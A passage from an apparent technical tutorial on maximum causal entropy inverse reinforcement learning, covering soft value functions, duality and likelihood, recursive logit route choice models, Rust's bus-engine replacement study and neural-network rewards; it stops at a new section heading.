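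Now average how often each driver makes each turn. The two drivers reach the second junction on 100% and 25% of trips, or 62.5% on average, and both succeed on 25%. A single policy with these frequencies has p = 0.625 and q = 0.25/0.625 = 0.4, and it succeeds on exactly 25% of trips. Its causal entropy is 1.08, against 0.56 for each of the original policies. These frequencies are occupancy measures. In terms of ρ(s,a), both the feature constraint and the traffic-balance equations are linear, and the causal entropy becomes

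H(ρ) = −Σ ρ(s,a) log(ρ(s,a) / Σ ρ(s,a′)),

where the inner sum runs over the actions a′ available in s. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) calls this situation hidden convexity, since H is strictly concave in ρ although the problem looks non-convex in π. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove the corresponding result for any strictly convex penalty on the policy and credit Ziebart and colleagues with the case of Shannon entropy.

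The 2010 proof sketch uses another set of variables, the probabilities P(A‖S) of whole action sequences, where each action depends only on the states and actions before it. In the delivery example, the product pq is one of these variables, so the success rate is linear in them. The proof sketch's claim is therefore correct for sequence probabilities, while Gleave and Toyer's is correct for π(a|s). The two are easy to confuse because the optimisation problem in the 2010 paper lists the step-by-step probabilities as its unknowns. Occupancy measures are more practical because they need only one number per state and action, whereas the number of sequences grows exponentially with the horizon.

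Convexity alone does not guarantee that the dual has a minimum. Slater's condition does, and in the form used here it requires a policy that matches the features and gives every available action a positive probability. The condition fails if the driver never takes the shortcut, because the accident count to match is then zero and only a policy that never takes the shortcut matches it. The dual objective becomes log(1 + exp(θ/2)), which approaches zero as θ goes to minus infinity but has no minimum. Ziebart and colleagues suggest letting the features match within a small tolerance, which avoids such cases. Zeng and colleagues also state strong duality as a theorem, but their proof derives the dual without arguing that the duality gap is zero. The occupancy-measure argument fills that gap in the proof, and the same change of variables works without discounting. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement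 Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (Alkır, Saldı and colleagues, 2026) applies it to large populations of interacting agents whose objective is long-run average reward.

### When the dual is maximum likelihood

In 2008, minimising the dual was the same as maximising the likelihood of the demonstrated paths. For the causal version, the natural likelihood scores each demonstrated action under the soft-optimal policy:

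ℓ(θ) = E[Σₜ γᵗ log π_θ(aₜ|sₜ)],

with the expectation over the expert's trajectories. The transition probabilities do not depend on θ and drop out. Replacing log π_θ by Q − V and cancelling successive terms as before gives

ℓ(θ) = θ·μᴱ − E[V(s₀)] = −g(θ).

At the optimum, the log-likelihood therefore equals minus the causal entropy. In the shortcut example, the log-likelihood is −0.325. Zeng and colleagues omit the minus sign in their theorem, but their algebra produces it.

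The equality holds only if the reward is linear and the trajectories run to the end of the problem. If the reward is not linear, θ·μᴱ is not the expert's total reward. Cutting an infinite trajectory off after T steps leaves a term γᵀV(s_T) that does not cancel, which is why *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) limits the equivalence to sufficiently long trajectories. With a non-linear reward the likelihood is still well defined, and Gleave and Toyer report that maximising it works well in practice, but the argument from feature matching and maximum entropy no longer justifies doing so.

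With γ below 1, ℓ is not an ordinary log-likelihood, because it gives later actions less weight. Anahtarci and colleagues argue that maximum likelihood is infeasible over an infinite horizon because the distribution over paths is ill-defined. This is a fair objection to a likelihood for whole infinite paths, but it does not affect the discounted sum of log action probabilities that Zeng and colleagues maximise, since that sum stays finite.

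Finite demonstrations also break the equality, and this matters more in practice. The cancellation requires the next states demonstrated after each state and action to occur in proportion to the true transition probabilities. Suppose that the driver's record covers 100 trips, with ten by the shortcut, and that seven of these ended in accidents instead of the expected five. Seven or more accidents in ten shortcut trips would occur about 17% of the time. Maximum likelihood uses only the choices, so it still gives a shortcut rate of 10% and a weight of −4.39. Solving the dual means matching the recorded average of 0.07 accidents per trip, which requires a shortcut rate of 14% and gives a weight of −3.63. This weight implies a greater tolerance of accidents, although the two extra accidents were due to chance.

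In general, with averages over the recorded trajectories in place of expectations, the log-likelihood equals −g(θ) plus the average of

Σₜ γᵗ⁺¹ (E[V(s′)|sₜ,aₜ] − V(sₜ₊₁)).

Each term is the expected value of the next state minus the value of the state that actually followed. The terms are zero when transitions are deterministic, and otherwise average to zero over many demonstrations. In a small sample they usually don't cancel, and because they depend on θ through V, they shift the optimum. The dual has no minimum if the sample has a higher accident rate than any policy could produce on average. This happens, for example, when the only recorded trip ends in an accident, which gives a rate of 1, while the highest attainable rate is 0.5.

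Ziebart and colleagues avoid this by computing the expert's feature expectations from the demonstrated choices and the known transition probabilities. A shortcut rate of 10% then gives 0.05 accidents whatever happened on the road, and the two estimates agree again. This requires a good estimate of the expert's choices in every state the expert might reach, which is rarely possible from a short record. Much of the later theory, including that of Anahtarci and colleagues and of Alkır and colleagues, assumes that the expert's exact feature expectations are known.

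### The worst-case guarantee

Jaynes's counting argument does not carry over directly to sequences of choices in a random world. Ziebart and colleagues justify maximising causal entropy differently, by extending a result by Peter Grünwald and Philip Dawid. Their justification uses log-loss, the average of −log π(a|s) over the actions the expert takes, which is large when a predictor gives those actions low probability. Theorem 3 in Ziebart and colleagues' paper (printed without the minus sign) shows that the maximum causal entropy policy has the smallest worst-case log-loss of any predictor, where the worst case is over every expert with the given feature expectations.

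Let π* be the maximum causal entropy policy, with weights θ*. By the same cancellation as before, its loss in predicting any expert with feature expectations μᴱ is E[V(s₀)] − θ*·μᴱ = g(θ*) = H(π*). This is the same for all such experts, so it is also the worst-case loss of π*. The policy π* is itself one of these experts, and no predictor can have a loss below H(π*) against it, because the true probabilities are always the best predictions. So no predictor has a lower worst-case loss than π*.

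In the delivery example, the maximum causal entropy policy is (0.625, 0.4), and its loss is 1.08 for every matching driver. Predicting even odds at both junctions gives a lower loss, 0.87, for the driver with p = 0.25 and q = 1, but a higher loss, 1.39, for the driver with p = 1 and q = 0.25.

The guarantee does not make π* the best predictor of any particular expert or ensure that its loss is small. If the features record nothing relevant, H(π*) is the loss of guessing at random, and the theorem establishes only that no other predictor has a lower worst-case loss. The theorem also assumes that the transition probabilities and the expert's exact feature expectations are known, so it does not cover an expert whose true averages differ from the estimates. Typical performance has to be measured experimentally. In a simulated test on car repairs, Ziebart and colleagues found that the causal model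 predicted a mechanic's next test or replacement better than a model based on past frequencies, even with a tenth of the training data.

Like Abbeel and Ng's guarantee, the theorem covers behaviour, not the recovery of θ, and it holds only when the transition probabilities are the same as in the demonstrations.

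## Why the soft value function has no general formula, and the cases that have one

The dual objective contains the soft value function V, which the soft Bellman equation defines only implicitly. For γ below 1, V always exists and is unique, and a computer can find it to any accuracy. But in general V has no closed form, meaning a fixed formula in the reward weights that needs no iteration to convergence.

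### Existence and computation

The proof that the soft Bellman equation has exactly one solution starts from the logarithm of a sum of exponentials. Adding ε to every exponent raises this logarithm by exactly ε, because a factor of exp(ε) comes out of the sum. So if two guesses at Q differ by at most ε everywhere, the values V that they imply also differ by at most ε. The soft Bellman equation multiplies these values by γ, so the updated guesses differ by at most γε. Zeng and colleagues prove in this way that the update is a contraction, meaning that it brings any two guesses closer together by a fixed factor. There cannot be two different solutions, because the update would have to bring them closer together while leaving each unchanged. Banach's fixed-point theorem guarantees that a solution exists.

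The same property means that V can be computed by soft value iteration, which starts from any guess and applies the equation repeatedly. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that after k rounds the largest error is at most γᵏ times the initial error. Cutting the error by a factor of 1,000 therefore takes at most 66 rounds at γ = 0.9 and 688 at γ = 0.99. The lecture note also notes that the logarithm of a sum of exponentials exceeds the maximum by at most log n, where n is the number of actions. V therefore lies between the ordinary optimal value and that value plus log n/(1−γ).

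### Staying or leaving

A problem with a single state is enough to show why there is no formula. A driver waiting in a taxi rank can stay, which pays r and leads back to the same state, or leave, which pays 0 and ends the problem. The soft Bellman equation is

V = log(exp(r + γV) + 1),

and with x = exp(V) it becomes

x = exp(r)·x^γ + 1.

How hard this is to solve depends on γ. At γ = 0 the future does not count, and V = log(1 + exp(r)). At γ = 1 the equation is linear, with the solution x = 1/(1 − exp(r)), which makes sense only for negative r. At γ = 1/2, writing y for the square root of x gives y² − exp(r)·y − 1 = 0, so

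V = 2 log[(exp(r) + √(exp(2r) + 4))/2].

At γ = 0.9, substituting x = y¹⁰ removes the fractional power and gives y¹⁰ − exp(r)·y⁹ − 1 = 0. Abel and Ruffini proved that there is no general formula in radicals, meaning one built from arithmetic and roots, for solving polynomial equations of degree five or more. Some particular equations of these degrees, such as y¹⁰ = 2, can still be solved in radicals. But at r = 0 the probability of staying, p = 1/y, satisfies p¹⁰ + p = 1, and Galois theory shows that no expression in radicals solves that equation.

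| γ | Equation to solve | V at r = −1 | V at r = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Linear | 0.313 | 0.693 |
| 0.5 | Quadratic | 0.366 | 0.962 |
| 0.9 | Degree 10 | 0.434 | 1.802 |
| 0.99 | Degree 100 | 0.456 | 3.399 |
| 1 | Linear | 0.459 | Infinite |

The value changes smoothly with γ, including at γ = 0.9, and soft value iteration finds it easily. Starting from V = 0 with r = 0, ten rounds give 1.740, an error of 0.062, which is well below the general bound of 0.628.

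Whether the solution has a formula depends on which functions a formula may contain. With z = exp(r), it can be written as the infinite series x = 1 + z + γz² + γ(3γ−1)z³/2 + …, which at γ = 0.9 converges for r below about 0.33. Computing x this way still requires iterating to convergence, since it means adding terms until they are negligible.

### Why discounting and chance both break linearity

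With many states, write x(s) = exp V(s). Exponentiating the soft Bellman equation gives

x(s) = Σₐ exp(r(s,a)) Π x(s′)^(γP(s′|s,a)),

where the product runs over next states. The discount factor and the transition probabilities have both become exponents. If γ is 1 and each action has a single possible result, that result has an exponent of 1, the others have an exponent of 0, and the equations are linear. Otherwise fractional powers appear, except in the trivial case γ = 0.

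Random transitions can cause the same problem even without discounting. Suppose the driver who stays has a 50% chance of being sent home after collecting r. The equation is then x = exp(r)·x^½ + 1, the same as for γ = 1/2. If the chance is 10%, the result is again the polynomial of degree ten.

The 2008 backward pass of Ziebart and colleagues averages x instead of log x, so its equations stay linear even with random transitions. With a 50% chance of being sent home, this gives x = exp(r)(x/2 + 1/2) + 1, whose solution is (2 + exp(r))/(2 − exp(r)) as long as exp(r) is below 2. At r = 0, the approximate V is 1.10 and the causal one is 0.96. The approximate value is never lower than the causal one, because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so the 2008 formula can overestimate V when transitions are random.

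### Networks with a destination

The simplest case with a formula is a one-step decision, where V is the logarithm of the sum of exponentiated rewards, like log Z for the loaded die. The most useful case is a deterministic, undiscounted problem with a goal, such as a trip through a road network.

Suppose that roads run both ways between junctions A and C, and that each junction also has a road to the destination. The exponentiated rewards are 0.4 from A to C, 0.3 from C to A, 0.2 from A to the destination and 0.5 from C to the destination. Then

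Z(A) = 0.4 Z(C) + 0.2,

Z(C) = 0.3 Z(A) + 0.5.

Substitution gives Z(A) = 0.4/(1 − 0.12) = 0.455 and Z(C) = 0.636. The 0.12 is the weight of one lap from A to C and back, and 1/(1 − 0.12) = 1 + 0.12 + 0.12² + … sums the weights of zero laps, one lap, two laps and so on. In matrix form the equations are z = Mz + b, where M holds the exponentiated rewards of the roads between junctions and b holds those of the final roads. The solution is z = (I − M)⁻¹b, so one matrix inversion replaces the sum over infinitely many paths.

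Transport researchers derived this solution differently. Fosgerau, Frejinger and Karlstrom (2013) proposed what is now called the recursive logit in *A link based network route choice model with unrestricted choice set*. In their model, each road out of a junction has an extra random utility that the traveller sees but the researcher does not, and the traveller takes the best road rather than choosing at random. If these utilities are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution with mean zero, the expected value of the best road is the logarithm of the sum of exponentials, and the soft Bellman equation follows. Fosgerau and colleagues showed that their model is equivalent to a single choice among infinitely many paths, and applied it to a network of more than 7,000 road links.

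In *A tutorial on recursive models for analyzing and predicting path choice behavior*, Zimmermann and Frejinger (2019) conclude that the recursive logit and the 2008 path model are equivalent and differ in how they are solved. Ziebart and colleagues stopped the backward pass after a fixed number of rounds, whereas the recursive logit solves the linear equations without that approximation. The equivalence also means that researchers cannot tell from route data whether drivers randomise or respond to unrecorded factors.

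The formula works only if the sum over paths is finite, which requires the largest eigenvalue of M to be below 1. Otherwise the matrix inverse may still exist, but the result is meaningless. In the taxi rank with γ = 1 and exp(r) = 2, for example, x is a sum of positive numbers, but the formula gives x = −1. *Capturing positive network attributes during the estimation of recursive logit models* (Oyama, 2022) reports that earlier researchers often tried to keep the eigenvalue below 1 during optimisation by leaving out attractive features of roads and adding a large fixed penalty for U-turns. This is a poor solution for modelling pedestrians, who may go out of their way to walk along a green street.

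With discounting, V exists for all weights, even in a network with loops, where the undiscounted formula sometimes fails. But that formula no longer applies, and Zimmermann and Frejinger report that the discounted recursive logit has to be solved by value iteration instead.

Making the model more realistic can also easily make the equations nonlinear. Like the 2008 model, the recursive logit ignores the similarity between overlapping routes. Mai, Fosgerau and Frejinger (2015), in *A nested recursive logit model for route choice analysis*, account for this similarity by giving each road link its own scale μ for the random utilities. With z = exp(V/μ), the next link's z is then raised to the power μ(next link)/μ(current link), so the equations again contain fractional powers. Zimmermann and Frejinger report that in one study of cyclists on a network of 42,384 links, the linear model, with 14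 parameters, took an hour to estimate, and the nested one, with 15, took 336 hours. Software and starting points affect such times, but estimation computes the value functions so often that a slower method for them adds substantially to the total.

### When the agent can buy better odds

Random transitions do not always spoil the equations. In Todorov, in *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems*, the agent chooses the probabilities of the next state directly. There is a default distribution p(s′|s), and the agent pays the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its chosen distribution and the default. If q(s) is the cost of being in state s and z(s) is the exponential of minus the lowest expected future cost, then

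z(s) = exp(−q(s)) Σ p(s′|s) z(s′).

This equation is linear and, like the 2008 approximation, averages exponentials over chance outcomes. The average is exact here because the agent can change the odds by accepting a penalty. *Efficient computation of optimal actions* (Todorov, 2009) gives an example in which the default is a fair coin, heads carries a penalty of 1, and tails carries none. The best choice is to bias the coin so that heads comes up 27% of the time. The same equation misdescribes a taxi driver because the driver cannot change the odds of an accident in this way.

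Todorov found linear equations for finite horizons, total cost and average cost per step, in both discrete and continuous problems. Discounting makes the equation nonlinear because it again raises z to a power, but Todorov observed that iteration still converged quickly.

An ordinary problem can sometimes be approximated by a linear one. Todorov did this for a machine with 100 levels of wear and ten levels of repair spending. The resulting policy cost 0.9% more than the optimal one, while a random policy cost 64% more. The method had no theoretical error bounds. The approximation looks riskier for inferring rewards than for planning, because any errors in how the linear problem represents what the agent can do would distort the fitted weights.

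The linear case is even easier if only the rewards at the possible goals are unknown. *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control* writes the solution as exp(v) = MP exp(r), where r lists the goal rewards and P gives the default probabilities of stepping from each non-goal state to each goal. The paper describes M as a measure of closeness between the non-goal states. M depends on the default policy and the costs along the way but not on r, so one matrix inversion is enough for every choice of goal rewards. If the unknown weights also affect the costs along the way, M changes with them.

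### Linear dynamics and quadratic rewards

Ziebart and colleagues give a formula for the soft value function when states and actions are continuous, the next state is a linear function of the current state and action plus Gaussian noise, and the reward is quadratic. For example, suppose a cart on a track is at position s, a push of size a moves it to s + a plus noise, and the reward is −s² − a². The driver then wants to be near zero without pushing hard.

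Suppose that the value at the next step is −ds² plus a constant. The noise only changes the constant. Then Q(s,a) is quadratic in a, exp(Q) is a bell curve in a, and the integral that replaces the sum over actions has a known formula. The result is again quadratic:

V(s) = −(1 + d/(1+d))s² + constant.

At the last step, d is 1. Going back one step at a time, it is 1.5, 1.6 and 1.615, and it approaches 1.618. The policy is a normal distribution with mean −ds/(1+d) and variance 1/(2(1+d)), where d is the value from the next step. With several dimensions, d becomes a matrix and the update becomes a matrix recursion. Ziebart and colleagues' printed recursion leaves the action reward out of one block, although the expression for Q just above it includes that term. In the cart example, this omission would cancel everything except the current step's −s².

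This case does not depend on linear equations for exp(V), so it still has a formula when transitions are random and rewards are discounted. A discount factor only replaces d with γd on the right-hand side. The problem stays solvable because averaging a quadratic over Gaussian noise, or taking the log-integral of its exponential, always gives another quadratic. The weights must still penalize large actions enough to keep the integral finite.

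Ziebart and colleagues tested the formula on a simulated helicopter with linearised dynamics, using five deliberately imperfect demonstrations of hovering, each 100 steps long. Maximum margin planning produced a controller that did badly under the true reward, because no optimal behaviour matched the demonstrations. The optimal controller for the reward learned with causal entropy did better than the demonstrations. However, the true reward was quadratic, like the learned one, so the test did not cover a wrong choice of reward family.

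### Finite horizons

If the problem ends after T steps, computing V doesn't require iterating until it converges. Ziebart and colleagues' backward pass starts with the rewards of the last step, which has no future value to add, and works back one step at a time. For the taxi rank, one step gives log(1 + exp(r)), two steps give log(1 + exp(r)(1 + exp(r))^γ), and each further step adds another level of nesting.

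Strictly speaking, this is a closed form for every finite problem, including those with discounting and random transitions, but it is long. A computer has to evaluate a term for every state, action and possible next state at every step, so the work grows in proportion to T. Writing it as a single expression would make it far longer, because each value would have to contain copies of the values after it. Networks without loops also allow this kind of backward calculation, and Zimmermann and Frejinger recommend such networks where the application permits.

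Oyama used a finite horizon to avoid the recursive logit's estimation failures. The method caps the number of choices in a trip and, at each stage, excludes places from which the destination cannot be reached in the remaining choices. Each pair of stage and place has its own value, so a traveller with few choices left heads for the destination more directly. Estimation worked from every starting point tried, including where the original model failed, and the results showed that pedestrians like street greenery. The cap is a modelling decision, and Oyama warns that it may affect the estimated weights.

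### Large, continuous and unknown problems

All of these calculations store one value per state, except in the linear-quadratic case, where a few matrices describe the whole function. A robot arm with ten joints, each with 20 possible positions, has 20¹⁰ states, or about ten trillion, even without counting speeds. With that many states, a practical method has to represent V with a function that has fewer parameters, such as a neural network. The contraction argument then no longer guarantees convergence, because fitting this function after each round can increase the errors that the round just reduced.

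With continuous actions, the sum becomes an integral, log ∫ exp(Q(s,a)) da, which rarely has a formula unless Q is quadratic in a. V also depends on the units of the action. For example, measuring a push in centimetres instead of metres multiplies the integral by 100, which adds log 100, or about 4.6, to the reward at every step. This favours longer trips unless all trips have the same length. Measuring entropy relative to a reference policy avoids the problem. With that definition, *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that a unique solution exists on general state and action spaces if rewards are bounded and γ is below 1. *Will it Blend?* (2018) sketches an argument that soft value iteration also converges without discounting, for problems that a suitable policy is certain to finish.

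When the transition probabilities are unknown, a learner sees only samples of next states. Putting one sampled V(s′) in place of its average inside the logarithm makes V too high on average, because the logarithm of a sum of exponentials is convex. The equation for Q avoids this bias:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[log Σ exp Q(s′,a′)],

where the sum runs over the next actions a′. The average is now on the outside, so for a fixed guess at Q, one sampled next state gives an unbiased estimate of the right-hand side. The linear equation for z has the same advantage. Todorov's Z-learning repeatedly moves z(s) a little towards exp(−q(s)) z(s′) for an observed next state. On a small grid it learned as fast as Q-learning, the standard method for learning action values from samples, and on a larger grid it was faster. Both methods still need many samples before they settle.

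### The weights remain to be found

A formula for V would make the dual objective explicit but would not minimise it. The loaded die already had an explicit dual function, and its θ still required a numerical search. A few problems are simple enough to solve completely. In the taxi rank with γ = 1, let θ be the reward for staying and suppose that drivers stay n times on average. Then

g(θ) = −log(1 − exp(θ)) − nθ,

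and setting the slope to zero gives θ = log(n/(n+1)), or −0.223 for n = 4. With several features, each weight affects the expected counts of all the others, and the resulting equations usually have no such solution. (The reverse calculation, from known values to rewards, needs no equation-solving, and methods from 2021 onwards make use of it.)

Each new θ also gives a new matrix M and a new linear system to solve. Inverting a dense matrix for a network the size of Pittsburgh's would take on the order of 10¹⁶ multiplications, so it makes sense to use a method that takes advantage of the fact that most pairs of junctions are not directly connected. Todorov suggests either factorising the matrix or using an iterative linear solver. The iterative solver finds the solution by repeated approximation, even though this case has a formula.

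## Solving the dual exactly: the nested loop

The dual objective is convex and its gradient is a difference of feature expectations, so gradient descent finds the minimum as long as something supplies the gradient. Gleave and Toyer set out the standard algorithm, which is a loop inside a loop. It starts from any weights, such as θ = 0, and repeats four steps:

1. Compute the reward θ·φ(s,a) for every state and action, and apply the soft Bellman equation to a guess at V until V stops changing.
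2. Compute the policy, π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)).
3. Start from the distribution over starting states, move it forward with the policy and the transition probabilities, multiply by γ at each step, and add up the visits ρ(s,a). The visits times the features give μ(π).
4. Replace θ with θ − η(μ(π) − μᴱ), where η is a step size. Stop if the gap between μ(π) and μᴱ is small enough.

The inner loop runs within step 1, and the outer loop repeats all four steps. In code, a large Q makes exp(Q) overflow, so Snoswell and colleagues recommend subtracting the largest exponent before exponentiating and adding it back after taking the logarithm.

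Steps 1 and 3 take nearly all the computation. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) estimate that one round of value iteration takes on the order of |S|²|A| operations, for |S| states and |A| actions, because each state and action needs an average over all next states. The number of rounds is roughly proportional to 1/(1−γ). A round of the forward pass takes about as many operations. With 1,000 states, ten actions and γ = 0.99, 100 weight updates with 688 rounds in each pass take about 1.4 trillion multiplications. If each action has only five possible next states, the total falls to about 7 billion. The number of features has little effect on the total because each feature adds only one sum over states and actions per update.

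### A descent in the taxi rank

The driver can stay in the rank for a reward of θ or leave for a reward of 0, with γ = 0.9. If the driver stays with probability p each time, the expected discounted number of stays is p + γp² + γ²p³ + …, or p/(1 − γp). If the demonstrations give a count of 3, the dual objective is V − 3θ, and its slope is the model's count minus 3. With a step size of 0.1, the loop runs as follows.

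| Updates so far | θ | V | Probability of staying | Expected count | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.802 | 0.835 | 3.361 | 0.361 |
| 1 | −0.0361 | 1.686 | 0.815 | 3.056 | 0.056 |
| 2 | −0.0417 | 1.670 | 0.812 | 3.012 | 0.012 |
| 3 | −0.0429 | 1.666 | 0.811 | 3.003 | 0.003 |
| Minimum | −0.0432 | 1.665 | 0.811 | 3 | 0 |

At θ = 0 the model stays too often, because staying leads to further choices and each choice adds entropy. A slightly negative reward for staying corrects this. The minimum is easy to check by hand. A count of 3 requires p = 30/37, so V = log(37/7) and θ = log(30/37) + 0.1 log(37/7). This calculation works only because one count determines the whole policy here.

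Near the minimum, the slope changes by about 7.8 per unit of θ, so any fixed step size above 2/7.8, or about 0.26, makes each overshoot larger than the last. Newton's method instead calculates each step by dividing the slope by its rate of change, and reaches −0.0402 in one update and −0.0432 in two. With many features, programs often use L-BFGS, which estimates the curvature from successive gradients.

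### When the inner loop stops early

The gradient is exact only if V is. Suppose that V is off by at most ε in every state. Then Q is off by at most γε, which can shift at most γε/2 of the probability in any state from some actions to others. For a feature between 0 and 1, the expected future total lies between 0 and 1/(1−γ), and the discounted visits also add up to 1/(1−γ). Each component of the gradient is therefore off by at most

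γε / (2(1−γ)²).

This is 45ε at γ = 0.9 and 4,950ε at γ = 0.99.

Such errors can change the conclusion. If the inner loop in the taxi rank example starts from V = 0 and stops after five rounds, it gives V = 1.526 and an expected count of 2.65 at θ = 0. The slope is then −0.35 instead of 0.36, so the first update moves θ in the wrong direction. Always stopping after five rounds would lead to θ = 0.068, which wrongly implies that drivers like waiting. The fitted weight compensates for the unfinished V, which underestimates future value.

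A program can't measure ε directly, but it can compute how much the last round changed V. If one more round would change V by at most δ, then V is within δ/(1−γ) of the solution. Rawat and Rust give this bound for the ordinary Bellman equation, and it holds for the soft one for the same reason. They also note that adding a constant to V everywhere leaves the policy unchanged, so an error in the overall level of V is harmless in a problem that never ends. Such an error does matter in the taxi rank, because leaving has a fixed value of zero.

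A simple remedy is to start each inner loop from the previous V. The first weight update changes V by only 0.116, so the next inner loop starts close to its solution. Methods from 2022 onwards go further and run only a small part of the inner loop for each weight update.

### Harold Zurcher's bus engines

Economists were using this nested loop two decades before Ziebart and colleagues. In *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, Rust (1987) studied the decisions of Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Each month, Zurcher could keep a bus's engine or replace it. Rust wanted to infer the costs behind these choices from ten years of records, and described this as the "inverse" of finding the best replacement policy from known costs.

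Rust first considered a model in which monthly mileage follows an exponential distribution. The best policy is then to replace an engine once its mileage passes a fixed threshold, and the likelihood has an explicit formula. But in the records, the standard deviation of monthly mileage was less than a third of the mean, whereas the two are equal in an exponential distribution. Replacement mileages also ranged from 82,400 to 387,300, which no single threshold can explain. Rust therefore solved a more realistic model numerically.

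In that model, keeping and replacing each have an extra cost or benefit every month that Zurcher knows and the researcher does not, such as a driver's report that the bus is running smoothly or a lack of free service bays. If these taste shocks are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, averaging over them gives the soft Bellman equation, as in the later recursive logit. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* proves that, for the same reward, the two models have exactly the same V and the same policy when the shocks have mean zero and the standard scale.

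Rust's outer loop climbs the likelihood and the inner loop solves for the value function, but with a faster method than soft value iteration. The Newton–Kantorovich method replaces V with

V + (I − γP_π)⁻¹(TV − V),

where TV is the result of one ordinary round and P_π holds the probabilities of moving between states under the current policy. In the taxi rank at θ = 0, this gives 1.260, 1.739, 1.801 and 1.802 in four steps, whereas soft value iteration needs ten rounds to reach 1.740. Each step has to solve a system of linear equations, at a cost of about |S|³ operations. That is worthwhile when γ is close to 1. Rust used a monthly discount factor of 0.9999, with which soft value iteration can need 69,000 rounds to cut the error by a factor of 1,000. The matrix inverse also gives the slope of V, as (I − γP_π)⁻¹ times the policy's average features in each state, so no separate forward pass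 is necessary.

Rust divided mileage into 90 intervals. On an IBM PC, solving the inner problem took two Newton steps and about 60 seconds. Evaluating the likelihood of some 16,000 monthly observations and its derivatives took another three minutes, so the inner problem took a quarter of the computing time. With 900 intervals and the same general-purpose solver, the inner problem would have taken about a thousand times as long, or 17 hours for each trial value of the parameters.

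Unlike the maximum-entropy method, Rust's method estimates the mileage probabilities from the same records and maximises an ordinary likelihood that counts every month equally. The dual objective discounts later choices, so the two methods can give different weights from the same data. The purposes also differ. According to Rawat and Rust, economists mainly want to predict the effects of new policies, while machine-learning researchers want to train agents. Rust, for example, used the fitted model to derive a demand curve for replacement engines.

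The estimates also show how much the inferred reward depends on the inner problem. For 37 buses bought in 1975, the cost of replacing an engine was estimated at 10.1 units and the rise in monthly running costs at 0.0023 units for every 5,000 miles. These are the units of the taste shocks, because, as *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) notes, choices alone cannot separate the scale of the reward from the amount of randomness. Replacing one of these engines cost $7,513 on average, so a unit is about $746 and the rise is about $1.71 a month. When Rust assumed that Zurcher ignored the future (γ = 0), the estimated rise was 31 times as large in the same units, since only a steep rise in this month's costs could then justify a new engine. Yet the log-likelihood fell by only 1.9, so two very different rewards fitted the choices almost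 equally well, and the choice between them depended largely on the assumption about foresight.

### Penalties on the weights

Even an exact solver can produce useless weights if the feature averages are noisy. Dudík, Phillips and Schapire (2007), in *Maximum Entropy Density Estimation with Generalized Regularization*, explain that a sample average almost never equals the true expectation, so the true distribution usually violates the matching constraints. They mapped where bird species live, often from a hundred sightings or fewer. With enough features, a model that matches the averages exactly predicts a species only in conditions where someone has already seen it. A driver model with a separate feature for every road segment has the same problem, because the weight of any segment missing from the recorded trips goes to minus infinity.

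The remedy is to let the match miss. Dudík and Schapire (2006), in *Maximum entropy distribution estimation with generalized regularization*, treat many forms of this relaxation together. Suppose that the expected value of feature j may differ from the demonstrated one by up to βⱼ. The maximisation can then also choose the target u within these limits, and the best choice for given weights adds βⱼ|θⱼ| for each feature:

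g(θ) = E[V(s₀)] − θ·μᴱ + Σ βⱼ|θⱼ|.

This is an ℓ₁ penalty, which can set weights to exactly zero. In the taxi rank example, θ = 0 already gives a count within 0.5 of the target, so with a tolerance of 0.5 the weight stays at zero. If the maximisation instead allows any mismatch but subtracts the mismatch's squared length divided by 2α, the dual objective gains a squared penalty, α‖θ‖²/2.

The unpenalised dual has no minimum for the driver who never takes the risky shortcut, but either penalty gives a finite answer. With a tolerance of 0.01 accidents per trip, the weight on accidents is −7.78 and the model predicts the shortcut on 2% of trips. With a tolerance of 0.001, the weight is −12.4. A squared penalty with α = 0.01 gives a weight of −4.59 and predicts the shortcut on 9% of trips. The record shows only that this driver avoids the shortcut, so the size of the weight depends on the analyst's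 choice of penalty.

Dudík and colleagues offer some guidance on that choice. For n features between 0 and 1 and m independent samples, they show that with a suitable ℓ₁ penalty, the fitted model's expected log-loss exceeds that of any exponential model with weights θ by at most a term of order ‖θ‖₁√(log n / m). Going from 100 features to 10,000 therefore only doubles the number of samples needed for the same bound. Ziebart and colleagues suggest that the analysis extends to the causal model. The penalty adds a simple term to the gradient but doesn't make V easier to find, so the inner loop still has to run for every θ.

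### Rewards from a neural network

A weighted sum of features cannot express every reward. Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced it with a neural network that takes the features of a state and outputs its reward. The inner loop is unchanged, because it needs only a table of rewards. The gradient becomes

Σ (ρ_π(s,a) − ρᴱ(s,a)) ∂r(s,a)/∂θ,

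where ρᴱ holds the expert's visits. The first factor is the gap between the model's visits and the expert's, and backpropagation, the usual way of differentiating a neural network, supplies the second. Wulfmeier and colleagues also used weight decay, which is a squared penalty on the network's weights.

The objective is still convex in the table of rewards, but the table is no longer linear in θ, so convexity in θ is no longer guaranteed. Suppose that the reward for staying in the taxi rank is θ₁θ₂, about the smallest possible two-layer network. Both (0.208, −0.208) and (−0.208, 0.208) give the best reward, −0.0432. At their midpoint, (0, 0), the reward is zero and the objective is higher, but both derivatives vanish, so gradient descent that starts there never moves, even when the inner problem is solved exactly.

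Wulfmeier and colleagues tested the method on small artificial worlds with known rewards, using demonstrations in which 30% of the actions were random. In one test, each cell of a grid was red or blue. The reward was positive if exactly four of the nine cells in a neighbourhood were blue, negative if exactly five were, and zero otherwise. No weighted sum of the nine colours can represent this reward for every arrangement, because the reward rises at four blue cells and falls at five. The neural network recovered the reward accurately, while the linear method failed and a method based on Gaussian processes, which interpolate between similar examples, needed more demonstrations. On an easier benchmark with a smoother reward, the Gaussian-process method did well with fewer demonstrations than the network. The results support using the network where features interact in complicated ways, but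 these worlds were small enough that value iteration took little compute.

### Exact gradients for the path model

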